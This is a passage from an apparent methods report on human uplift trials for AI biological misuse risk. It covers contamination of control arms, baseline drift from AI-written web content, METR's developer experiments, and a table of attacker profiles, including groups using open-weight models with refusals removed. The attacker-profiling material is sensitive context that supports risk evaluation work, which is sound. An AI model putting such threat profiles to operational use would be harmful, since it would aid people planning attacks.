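Participants in an internet-only control, unlike those in an earlier-model control, are not meant to have AI. They may still use it by accident, because the search engines, browsers and websites they rely on now have AI built in. When they do, their results reflect some help from AI, so the trial will usually understate uplift.

### How AI entered ordinary search

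Search engines have long used machine learning to rank links, but users still had to open the pages and read them. The important change for a control arm came when search engines began to write answers. Google now shows a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, and its AI Mode offers a conversation instead of a list of links. Microsoft has put its Copilot chatbot into the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Browser assistants can summarize the open page, and some scholarly databases and video sites answer questions about a paper or a recording.

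Discussion sites also have built-in AI tools. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues let controls read Reddit and Twitter but barred AI tools including Reddit Answers, which is part of Reddit, and Grok, which is built into Twitter (now X). So researchers can't keep AI out of a control group just by banning the chatbots' own websites.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that controls always have some technology, and that some of it "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Hong and colleagues barred tools based on language models. This rule is workable because it excludes generated answers but allows ordinary search ranking.

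Even if AI summaries are rare, most participants will eventually see one. If a share s of searches returns a summary, someone who runs k searches sees at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With a summary on one search in ten, a participant who runs 30 searches has a 96% chance of seeing one. The average rate for all web searches is not a safe guide, because technical questions about biology may produce summaries more or less often than other searches. Researchers would learn more by running the searches their participants are likely to make and counting the summaries.

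The effect of an AI summary also depends on how participants use it. Someone who scrolls past it gets nothing from it, and someone who reads it and then opens the sources may only save a few minutes. People who treat the summary as the answer are a larger risk to the comparison, because they are using AI much as the AI arm does.

### Built-in features and after-hours use

The *STREAM* reporting standard has an appendix on human uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. McCaslin and colleagues describe two ways AI can reach the control arm. Some search engines and other sites have AI built in, which makes the control less "clean", so they suggest barring control participants from certain search engines or websites, or using other workarounds. Participants can also use commercial AI tools "after hours" to help with the study's tasks.

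Patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot at home. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger issue in AI trials than in drug trials, especially in AI trials with an internet-only control.

Built-in AI features tend to give a little help to nearly everyone in the control arm, often without their asking for it. Fewer people probably use AI after hours, but they know they are breaking the rules and may get far more help. Software on the study's laptops can deal with the built-in features but has no effect on after-hours use.

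Good pay can increase after-hours AI use. McCaslin and colleagues recommend paying participants in a way that makes them about as motivated as the attackers they stand in for, for instance with bonuses for reaching milestones, but warn that bonuses also give people a reason to break the rules. Other participants will break the rules by accident, because they are careless or because nobody explained the rules clearly.

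Control participants can also benefit from AI without using it themselves, by talking to someone in the AI arm. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and use "contamination" only for controls who use the tools themselves. Spillover is most likely when participants share a class, a laboratory or an employer. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists cluster randomization among its remedies, meaning that researchers assign whole groups, such as classes, to one arm. Classmates then have the same access to AI, which reduces spillover. However, the trial has to be larger because people in the same class tend to get similar results, and cluster randomization doesn't stop control participants from using a chatbot at home.

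### How much uplift contamination hides

As before, p0 is the success rate without AI and p1 the rate with it. Suppose that a share c of the controls uses AI and gains its full benefit. Those people succeed at the rate p1 and the others at p0, so the control arm's success rate becomes

(1 − c) × p0 + c × p1

Subtracting this from p1 gives the difference the trial will observe on average:

observed difference = (1 − c) × (p1 − p0)

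Suppose the true success rate is 20% without AI and 40% with it, which is close to what Hong and colleagues planned for. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, the group's success rate rises to 25%. The observed difference then falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.6.

The trial also needs more people. The required sample is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so it increases by a factor of 1/(1 − c)², or about 1.8 here. The exact increase is slightly larger, from around 80 people per arm to around 150 for the usual 80% power, because success rates closer to 50% vary more by chance.

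| Share of controls who gain the full benefit of AI | Control success rate | Observed difference | Observed ratio | Approximate growth in sample needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 | None |
| 5% | 21% | 19 points | 1.9 | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 | 4 times |

A few rule-breakers therefore do little damage, but widespread use can leave a trial too small to detect a large effect.

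The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The controls who use AI gain as much from it as the AI arm does. Someone who asks a free chatbot two questions will gain less, while a determined cheater could gain more than an AI-arm participant who rarely opens the tool.
- They would have benefited from AI about as much as the average participant. People who turn to AI because they are stuck may benefit more.
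- They don't help the other controls.
- They use AI about as good as the AI being tested. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm had models without safety classifiers, which a control at home presumably didn't.

To relax the first assumption, let f be the fraction of the full benefit that contaminated controls receive. The observed difference is then (1 − c × f) × (p1 − p0). If 5% of the controls secretly use a chatbot and get the full benefit, the 20-point difference falls to 19. If all of them read AI summaries that provide a tenth of the full benefit, it falls to 18. AI summaries can therefore distort a result more than a few controls who secretly use a chatbot, even though nobody thinks of reading the summaries as cheating.

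Contamination of this kind shrinks an effect toward zero, but it doesn't turn a benefit into a harm. It is also unlikely to explain the main result of Hong and colleagues, a difference of −1.4 points with an upper confidence limit of +6.9. If AI really raised success by the 21.6 points they had planned for, about 68% of the controls would have had to get the full benefit of AI for contamination to reduce the difference even to 6.9 points.

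### What each defense misses

No single measure covers both built-in features and after-hours use.

| Defense | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking on the study's network | Stops access to known AI sites | New tools, phones on mobile data, and summaries sent from the same address as the search results |
| Managed laptops and phones | Limit apps, browser assistants and extensions | Participants' own devices |
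| Search settings without AI | Remove summaries and chat modes from the results page | AI on the sites that the results lead to, and participants who change the setting back |
| List of approved sites | Stops access to everything else | AI features inside the approved sites |
| Supervised sessions | Discourage visible rule-breaking | Evenings and weekends |
| Activity logs | Reveal AI use on the study's devices | Other devices, and whether someone read a summary on the screen |
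| Exit surveys | Can reveal use anywhere, if people admit it | Lies, lapses of memory, people who have left, and AI that participants didn't notice |

Hong and colleagues combined most of these measures. They blocked language models and AI overviews, set participants' browsers to open on a custom homepage, and used monitoring software to record which applications participants used and how long each window was active.

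The researchers say they blocked all *known* AI tools, which is the most any block can do. A site may add an AI assistant in the third week of an eight-week trial, and the firewall will let it through if it comes from an address the control group is allowed to visit. An easy safeguard would be to have a staff member run the same 20 searches on a control laptop every morning and check for AI-generated answers.

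Search settings are easier to use, but participants can undo them more easily. Someone using Google's "Web" tab, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, can return to the normal results with one click. Researchers could enforce the setting with managed laptops and use logs to see when anyone changed it.

A strict list of approved sites can inflate the measured uplift, because much of what helps a novice is on pages that nobody would think to approve in advance, such as an old forum thread or a small supplier's instructions. Suppose the list cuts the controls' success rate from 20% to 15%. If the AI arm succeeds 40% of the time, uplift appears to be 25 points instead of 20. If a quarter of the controls also use AI at home, the observed difference falls to 0.75 × 25, or about 19 points, which is close to the correct 20 only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

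The AI arm should have the same list. Otherwise the trial measures the effect of the missing websites along with the effect of AI.

Supervision works best in short trials. OpenAI could watch its experts closely in 2024 because they took part for only five hours. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 20 hours of each day to themselves. A control participant who asked a chatbot about cell culture in the evening would have broken the bans on AI and on studying at home, but the study's software couldn't have detected it.

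Researchers therefore depend on what participants tell them. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that a trial could be followed by an "amnesty" period, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Several preferred giving participants incentives to comply over relying on monitoring alone. An amnesty is likely to work better if participants have already been paid, including any bonuses.

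### What to do with the people who used AI

Researchers who find contamination may want to remove the controls who used AI, and the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues included this among their solutions. Removing them can make the estimate worse. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 controls would succeed without AI and 40% of the AI arm succeeds, so the true difference is 20 points. The 25 controls who are struggling most, none of whom would have succeeded alone, turn to a chatbot. If it helps five of them succeed, the control arm's rate rises to 25% and the observed difference falls to 15 points. Removing all 25 leaves 20 successes among 75 people, a rate of about 27%, and the difference falls further, to about 13 points.

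Random assignment makes the arms comparable, and removing people because of something they did during the trial can undo that. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis and also report a corrected estimate, which is the observed difference divided by 1 − c. In this example, 15/0.75 gives the correct 20 points. The correction relies on the same assumptions as the dilution formula and on a good estimate of c, so researchers should show the result for several values of c.

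The exit survey in the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of c. It asked whether participants had used an AI tool during the study. Of the 76 controls, 65 answered "never", two said they had used one once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven didn't answer, because they had declined the survey when they withdrew or had lost contact with the study.

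Leaving out the four controls who reported using AI changed none of the conclusions. For the main outcome, it could hardly have done so, because only five controls completed the core sequence. Even if all four AI users had been among them, removing them would have left one success among 72 controls, against four among 77 people with AI, and that difference is still far from statistically significant. The check is more informative for cell culture, where the original result fell just short of significance. If all four had succeeded at cell culture, leaving them out would have made the difference significant.

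The dilution formula can estimate how much AI use in the control group could have reduced the measured difference. If all four of the 76 (5.3%) gained the full benefit of AI, the true difference in cell culture would be about 14.3 points instead of the observed 13.6. More pessimistically, if the seven people without answers also used AI, c would be 14.5% and the true difference about 16 points. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion.

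The survey may have undercounted AI use. It named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as examples, so someone who had read an AI summary that the firewall failed to block might have answered "never" in good faith. It may also have counted people who used a chatbot only for something unrelated, since the question didn't mention the laboratory tasks. But contamination would have had to be many times more common than participants reported to hide a large effect.

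### AI-free search or search as it is now

The more thoroughly a study keeps AI out of the control group's search tools, the less those tools resemble ordinary search engines, which increasingly include AI features. Attackers in 2026 use the same search engines as everyone else, including the AI summaries, and few will turn the summaries off. Paskov and colleagues describe a more general tradeoff, in which realistic settings make it harder to identify what caused a result, but tightly controlled ones may not reflect how people really use the technology.

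The objection that searching without AI has become unusual is weak if the aim is to estimate the effect of AI. Researchers remove AI from one arm to learn what would have happened without it. Similarly, a placebo isn't a bad control just because few people outside a drug trial would take one for an infection.

The case for allowing AI summaries in the control group's search results is much stronger if the control arm is supposed to represent what attackers can do today. The summaries are then part of the baseline, and blocking them makes the control arm too weak. Medical researchers make a similar choice when they compare a new treatment with the care patients normally receive instead of with a placebo.

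A trial with three arms could measure both. With invented figures:

| Arm | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Search with AI features removed | 20% |
| Search as it is now | 26% |
| Search as it is now, plus the model under test | 40% |

The full effect of AI is 20 points, which splits into two parts:

40 − 20 = (40 − 26) + (26 − 20) = 14 + 6

The new model adds 14 points to what anyone with a search engine can already do, and AI in search accounts for the other six. If a company ran only the first and third arms and announced that its model adds 20 points, it would be crediting the model with help that people already get from search. If it ran only the second and third, it could correctly report the 14 points but would miss the other six, which are also part of how much AI has increased the risk since 2021.

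The choice of control also determines what counts as contamination. Reading an AI summary breaks the conditions of the AI-free arm but not those of the arm with ordinary search. Consulting ChatGPT at home breaks the conditions of both, unless the researchers have decided that "current practice" includes chatbots. That would be a reasonable decision now that so many people have access to one, but the control is then closer to the earlier-model control than to internet search, and researchers should say which chatbots participants could use.

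Another practical drawback of ordinary search is that its AI can change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues warn that a developer can change the model in the AI arm without telling anyone. A search company can do the same, and researchers can't ask Google to keep one version of its summaries for eight weeks. If the summaries improve halfway through, the control arm's performance may improve too. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison as long as both arms see the change at the same time, but the result is measured against a mixture of two baselines. An AI-free control avoids this problem, though its search results can still include pages that people have written with AI.

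Whichever kind of search the controls use, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers report what they did to prevent contamination, and suggest describing notable cases of it and how these may have affected the results. Researchers should also name the search engine, give the dates of the trial and say whether AI summaries were on. In the example above, the first two arms could both be called "internet-only", despite a six-point difference between them.

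## AI-written web pages and participants used to AI

Even if researchers block every AI tool, control participants in 2026 still read web pages that AI wrote, and many of them have used chatbots for years. Both contribute to baseline drift, a change over time in what a control arm provides even if its description stays the same.

Random assignment still keeps the comparison within a single trial fair, but drift in the control condition makes it harder to compare trials from different years, or to use people with an AI-free search engine to represent conditions before AI.

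### How much of the web AI has written

Recent estimates of the share of web pages written with AI range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. They counted a page if AI had written or edited its text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled English pages from the same archive.

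Other studies count only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, ran 55,400 articles through three commercial detectors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by scoring 15 pages from each, to find sites that were mostly AI text.

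| Study | What it counted | Share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022; missed about 27% of fully AI-written English test texts |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Pew Research Center | Only those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Same detector |
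| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Used the detector that did best in their own tests |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT; missed 0.1% to 2.0% of AI test articles |
| He and Govindan | Sites new to the archive sample in early 2026 | 21% | Flagged 0.12% of human-written sites; missed about 2% of AI-written ones in the main tests |

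Detector errors can distort these figures in either direction. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written pages and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones, the true share of AI pages is

(*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Visokay and colleagues built a more complex version of this correction into their estimate, but Pew didn't correct its figure. With *f* at 10%, *a* at 1% and *s* at 72.5% (the rate Visokay and colleagues measured for the same detector), the correction would raise Pew's estimate only to about 12.6%. Yet Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8% a month later.

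Missed AI text therefore explains little of the gap. The two teams used different cutoffs for calling a page AI-written, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These differences may explain more of it. Because the two studies used the same archive and their figures still differ by a factor of three, it would be unwise to rely on either figure alone.

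Studies also report different trends for new articles and for all pages. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. Both can be right, because the AI share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join or replace old ones, even if the AI share of new pages is constant.

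AI-written sites from the newest models are harder to detect. In September 2026, He and Govindan's team generated 67 sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on the whole study would have cost over 300 times as much. He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds.

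### What searches return

Control participants see only the pages their searches return, and read only some of those. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles among top Google results, and interprets this as a sign that AI articles do badly in search. Some of the difference from the 50% figure may arise because search results can include pages from before ChatGPT.

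He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly AI text. That is close to the 14% of Google results that Graphite didn't attribute to people, although Graphite counted articles rather than sites. Bing ranked the AI sites almost as high as the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results was from a site that was mostly AI text.

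How-to questions are reasonably similar to what a novice types into a search engine, but a novice in a biology trial may visit different sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Someone who follows university protocols will therefore read less AI text than someone who relies on small commercial blogs. Researchers who log which pages their control participants open could run those pages through a detector and report the share that contain AI text, which would be more informative than an average for the whole web.

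### Whether AI-written pages help or hurt

A language model can turn a dense paper into steps that a beginner understands. If someone publishes those steps, control participants can read them without breaking any rule. Although they can't ask follow-up questions, they get some of the benefit of AI, which reduces the measured uplift.

AI text can also contain errors or push better pages down in search results. He and Govindan describe 18 sites, each with an invented author, that share one advertising account and have published over 290,000 posts. If pages like these slow the control group, uplift grows, because people in the AI arm can ask a model directly and depend less on search.

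The evidence on quality is mixed. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) flagged over 5% of newly created English articles as AI-generated and found that these were typically of lower quality. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text makes the web less accurate, though this doesn't show that accuracy held up. They did find signs that content is becoming more alike in meaning, so a beginner who checks an answer on several pages might find the same mistake on all of them.

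None of these studies measured whether people do better or worse at a task after searching a web with more AI text, so we don't know whether this drift makes the controls stronger or weaker. A trial could test this by giving one control arm ordinary search results and another the same results without the pages that a detector flags as AI-written.

### Participants who are used to AI

The share of US adults who use AI chatbots rose from 23% in 2023 to 33% in 2024 and 49% in February 2026, according to Pew surveys cited by Digital Applied (2026). About a quarter now use them daily.

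Past AI use could again help or hurt control participants. People who usually ask a chatbot may have become slower at choosing search terms and comparing sources, or may never have learned to do it well, which would increase measured uplift. But a student whose chatbot explained a laboratory technique last year still knows the technique after researchers block the chatbot, which reduces measured uplift.

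Experience with AI also affects how participants in the AI arm perform. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone completely new to generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Uplift could therefore rise from one trial to the next even if the model, tasks and website rules stayed the same.

Recruiting people who have never used a chatbot wouldn't solve the problem. They are a shrinking group who probably differ from everyone else in other ways too, and there is little reason to think attackers resemble them.

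### METR's trouble finding people to work without AI

METR had a related problem in its experiments with software developers. In these experiments, a developer describes a task and is then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it. METR estimates AI's effect on speed by comparing how long tasks take with and without permission to use AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

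In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to give up AI.

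Some developers declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

A made-up example shows how this biases the estimate. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take nine hours and the other 30 take two, so the total falls from 1,000 hours to 690, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the experiment finds a saving of only 10%. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate for the remaining 70 tasks, but those tasks aren't typical of the developer's work.

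Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the random assignment. If developers abandon the longest tasks in the control condition, the average time for completed tasks will be too low, and AI will seem to save less time than it does.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and METR's earlier study found that people's estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. If developers withhold tasks because they expect large gains that are often imaginary, the bias will be smaller. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have led developers to withhold tasks, although METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

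Selection of this kind also occurred in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one of its participants recalls not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on important or daunting tasks. If that was common, the 19% slowdown estimate may also have excluded tasks where AI was most useful.

Misuse trials usually set the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones they dread. They can still refuse to enroll, or leave when they learn which group they are in. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, as many controls as AI users attended nearly all of the trial, so lack of AI doesn't seem to have driven many controls away in 2025. It may drive away more in a 2027 trial.

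METR is also considering fixed tasks and shorter experiments, perhaps at higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit developers who dislike working without AI and would give the experiment less power to detect an effect.

### Rivalry and demoralization in the control arm

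Participants who aren't given a chatbot know it, unlike most patients who are given a placebo. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it is often infeasible to hide who has AI. Results may therefore depend partly on what participants expect AI to do.

Some control participants may try harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which social scientists call compensatory rivalry or the John Henry effect. Their extra effort raises the control arm's success rate and makes AI look less useful. Others may feel that they were given the worse condition and put in less effort, which makes AI look more useful. This reaction is known as resentful demoralization.

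If 30% of controls would succeed with normal effort and 50% of the AI arm succeeds, measured uplift is 20 points. Uplift would fall to 15 points if rivalry raised the control rate to 35%, and rise to 25 points if demoralization lowered it to 25%, even though the AI system contributes the same amount in each case.

Demoralization seems likely to become the more common reaction as people grow used to AI. One developer told METR that doing too much work "the old fashioned way" felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Hong and colleagues' control participants increasingly believed that AI would have helped them, which fits demoralization but doesn't show that they worked less hard.

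Researchers can look for both effects by comparing attendance, time on task and the number of attempts in each arm. They should interpret differences carefully, since AI can itself change how long people work. It may also help to pay both arms the same bonuses and to promise the control group access to the AI tools after the trial. Graders shouldn't know which arm produced an answer, but this only prevents biased scoring and doesn't stop participants' effort from differing between arms.

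### Comparing a 2024 trial with a 2026 trial

Two trials could set the same tasks, recruit the same kind of students and tell the controls to use the internet without AI, but still have different control conditions if one took place in early 2024 and the other in August 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of .com pages with AI text rose from 7.0% to 29.5% over that period. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from about a third to about half.

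The table shows two ways this could affect the result, again with invented figures. For simplicity, the AI arm does equally well in both years.

| | 2024 | 2026, if AI-written pages help beginners | 2026, if people have become worse at searching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI arm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Internet-only control | 30% | 36% | 24% |
| Difference | 20 points | 14 points | 26 points |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

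A reader comparing the differences would conclude that AI had become less helpful in one case and more helpful in the other, although people with AI succeeded at the same rate throughout. Both 2026 results would be correct for 2026, but it would be a mistake to attribute the change since 2024 to the models.

The AI arm would change too, since its participants search the same web and have more practice with chatbots. A real comparison between the two years would mix the effects of these changes with those of any improvement in the models.

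### What practitioners propose

One practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues in July and August 2025 said that comparison over time is "very difficult", because even if researchers repeated a study with the same people six months later, those people would be more familiar with language models. Another pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun a human trial on a newer model, as they can with a benchmark, because they would have to recruit a new group.

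Their main proposal for baselines is a set of shared conventions. Researchers would describe the technology or way of working that AI replaces, and use standard packages of control resources for common settings such as academic research. They also suggest shared libraries of tasks. These steps would remove avoidable differences between trials, but a standard package that includes web search would still change as the web changes.

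To address differences in skill, the practitioners suggest measuring participants' experience with AI before the trial and balancing it between the arms, or giving everyone introductory training. If successive trials published these measurements, readers could at least compare people with similar experience. Another proposal is for developers to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers. The AI arm could then use the same tool from year to year, but the web and the control participants' habits could still change.

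One practitioner wanted studies to separate how well people can use AI now from how well they would do with the same model a few years after its release, once they were better at using it. People often confuse the two. A company that publishes a model's weights needs to know about later use, because it can't withdraw the model when users improve.

### Remedies for drift

The easiest remedy is to limit search results to pages from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, but this depends on dates that are often missing or wrong. Only about 10% to 15% of the archived pages that Pew sampled had a publication date in their code, and He and Govindan warn that publishers may deliberately give false dates. Restricting searches to long-established sites wouldn't work either. Of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 68% already had a page in the Internet Archive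 before 2023, and some had since changed owners or purpose. A date limit also removes new papers and human-written guides, so it poorly represents what an attacker could find today.

An archived copy of the web gives researchers more control over what participants can read. Common Crawl has snapshots from before ChatGPT, and researchers could use the same one every year. This would come closer than live search to the fixed-year baseline in some company policies. But the archive underrepresents pages behind paywalls and logins, and often captures little text from pages that load their content dynamically. Researchers would also have to build a search engine for it, and the quality of that search engine would affect how well the control group did. For laboratory trials, the largest loss would be video, since participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

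Reusing the control arm from an older trial saves the most money, but the result then includes drift as well as uplift. With the figures from the middle column of the table above:

50 − 30 = (50 − 36) + (36 − 30) = 14 + 6

The apparent uplift is 20 points, but six of them come from changes in the baseline. Adding more people to the new AI arm would narrow the confidence interval without removing that six-point error. Researchers could run a small new control arm to check whether the baseline has changed. But with 76 people in each control arm and success rates around 55%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 16 points either way, so the check could easily miss a ten-point change.

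Researchers could run the same control arm every year to measure the drift instead of trying to prevent it. They would keep the rules, tasks and recruitment the same but use new participants each time, so that nobody benefits from practice. They would also have to keep the tasks secret, or solutions might appear online. To detect a rise from 55% to 65% between two years with the usual 80% power, they would need about 370 controls each year. A rise to 75% would take about 85. Recruiting that many people is more realistic for desk-based tasks than for eight weeks in a laboratory.

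Annual repeats still can't show whether the web or the people changed. For that, researchers could combine them with archived copies, using the same search software throughout:

| Participants | Copy of the web | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---:|
| Recruited in 2024 | 2024 | 30% |
| Recruited in 2026 | 2024 | 24% |
| Recruited in 2026 | 2026 | 31% |

The change in people lowers success by six points and the change in the web raises it by seven, so the first and last rows differ by only one point. The two changes may not cancel out on another task, so a stable control rate on one task is weak evidence that an old control arm is safe to reuse on others.

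## Matching control groups to the resources of attackers

A control arm would represent only one kind of attacker, even if it never drifted. Without AI, a government laboratory and an untrained person with a laptop would have very different success rates, so no single control arm can provide the counterfactual for both.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help. Organized groups can turn the same information into an operation by pooling their skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a high baseline, but even a small improvement could have a larger absolute effect when they have the specialist staff and advanced laboratories to exploit it. The review therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

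Companies rarely specify which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of the novice study discussed earlier) compared how 12 AI developers described attackers in their safety policies. Magic's policy was among the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

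Labels like "moderate" don't specify an attacker's resources well, because sources use them differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines "moderately capable groups" as having hundreds of researchers. Zhang's "moderate" level of funding goes up to $1 million, which would pay hundreds of researchers for a few weeks.

### Four attackers and what they already have

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and the others have five, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible attacker profiles, and researchers can run control arms for only a few of them.

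LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) use a shorter list in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, their report for the research organization MITRE. They describe an untrained dabbler, a disgruntled graduate student, a terrorist group and a nation state. The table below combines the two taxonomies. Its entries on literature and existing AI models are mostly inferences, because neither source covers them in detail.

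| Attacker | Skills | Money | Literature | Human help | Existing AI models | Matching control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | No relevant training | Under $1,000 | Free web pages and videos | None, or untrained friends | Chatbots, including open-weight ones hosted online | Novices working alone, with search and a good open-weight model |
| Trained individual | Graduate training | Under $1,000, plus a university's equipment | Journals through the university | Colleagues who don't know the purpose | The same, perhaps run privately | Graduate biologists working alone, with journals, an open-weight model and a few questions to a colleague |
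| Small funded group | Mixed, with at least one specialist | $50,000 to $1 million | Whatever it can buy | One another, and perhaps hired help | Open-weight models with refusals removed | Teams of about five, with a specialist, a budget, journals and such a model |
| State program | Specialists in most relevant fields | Over $10 million | Published work and its own secret research | A large expert staff | Open-weight models and perhaps its own | None that is realistic; expert teams can attempt parts of the work |

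To estimate what AI as a whole adds, researchers would remove the existing models from these control arms and leave everything else in place.

A profile's budget can rule out some controls. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, a lone novice with $1,000 could hire a mentor for less than seven hours, but the proposed expert-access control provides 36. A mentor therefore fits this profile only if somebody helps for free. Many attackers may have more to spend. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. $50,000 would be enough for a mentor, but the budget for a biological attack may differ from those of ordinary plots. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin program.

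The profile should also include time. In the American terrorism cases that Zhang cites, about half the attackers spent more than 95 days planning, and about a quarter spent more than 285. These figures are rough because only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates, but they suggest that Hong and colleagues' 56-day laboratory trial gave both arms less time than many attackers would take.

Equipment can also affect how useful AI is. In an early version of the Los Alamos study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A model may help more with common machines than with unusual ones, so the paper recommends choosing equipment that fits the attacker being studied.

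### Changing the people or changing the resources

Researchers can randomly assign participants a mentor, a journal subscription or an older model, but not a PhD. A trial can therefore show that a mentor changes how much AI helps. If AI helps experts more than students, the reason may be their expertise or something else about them, such as age or motivation. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that refused less often than the students' version.

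A comparison of novices who have AI with experts who don't changes both the people and the resources. To measure how much AI helps, each type of participant needs its own control arm:

| Participants (invented figures) | Search only | Search and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novices | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Trained biologists | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 1.3 |

The novices gain more as a ratio, but the biologists gain more in percentage points. An attacker with a high baseline can therefore get less relative uplift from a model and still achieve more additional successes.

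*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring expertise and experience with AI before the trial, then randomizing separately within each level. This stops one arm from getting most of the skilled participants by chance.

Researchers may also be able to imitate some expertise. Zhang suggests giving hints about the steps an attacker would already know, so that a test doesn't end in failure at a step the attacker could complete without AI. In a human trial, this could make novices a cheap substitute for trained participants. But hints don't supply judgment, so a novice who has them may still accept a wrong answer that a biologist would reject.

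### Whether AI replaces a mentor or adds to one

A factorial design tests every combination of resources. With two resources, a mentor and AI, it has four groups, all of which can search the internet.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mentor | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Mentor | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

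(45 − 35) − (40 − 20) = −10 points

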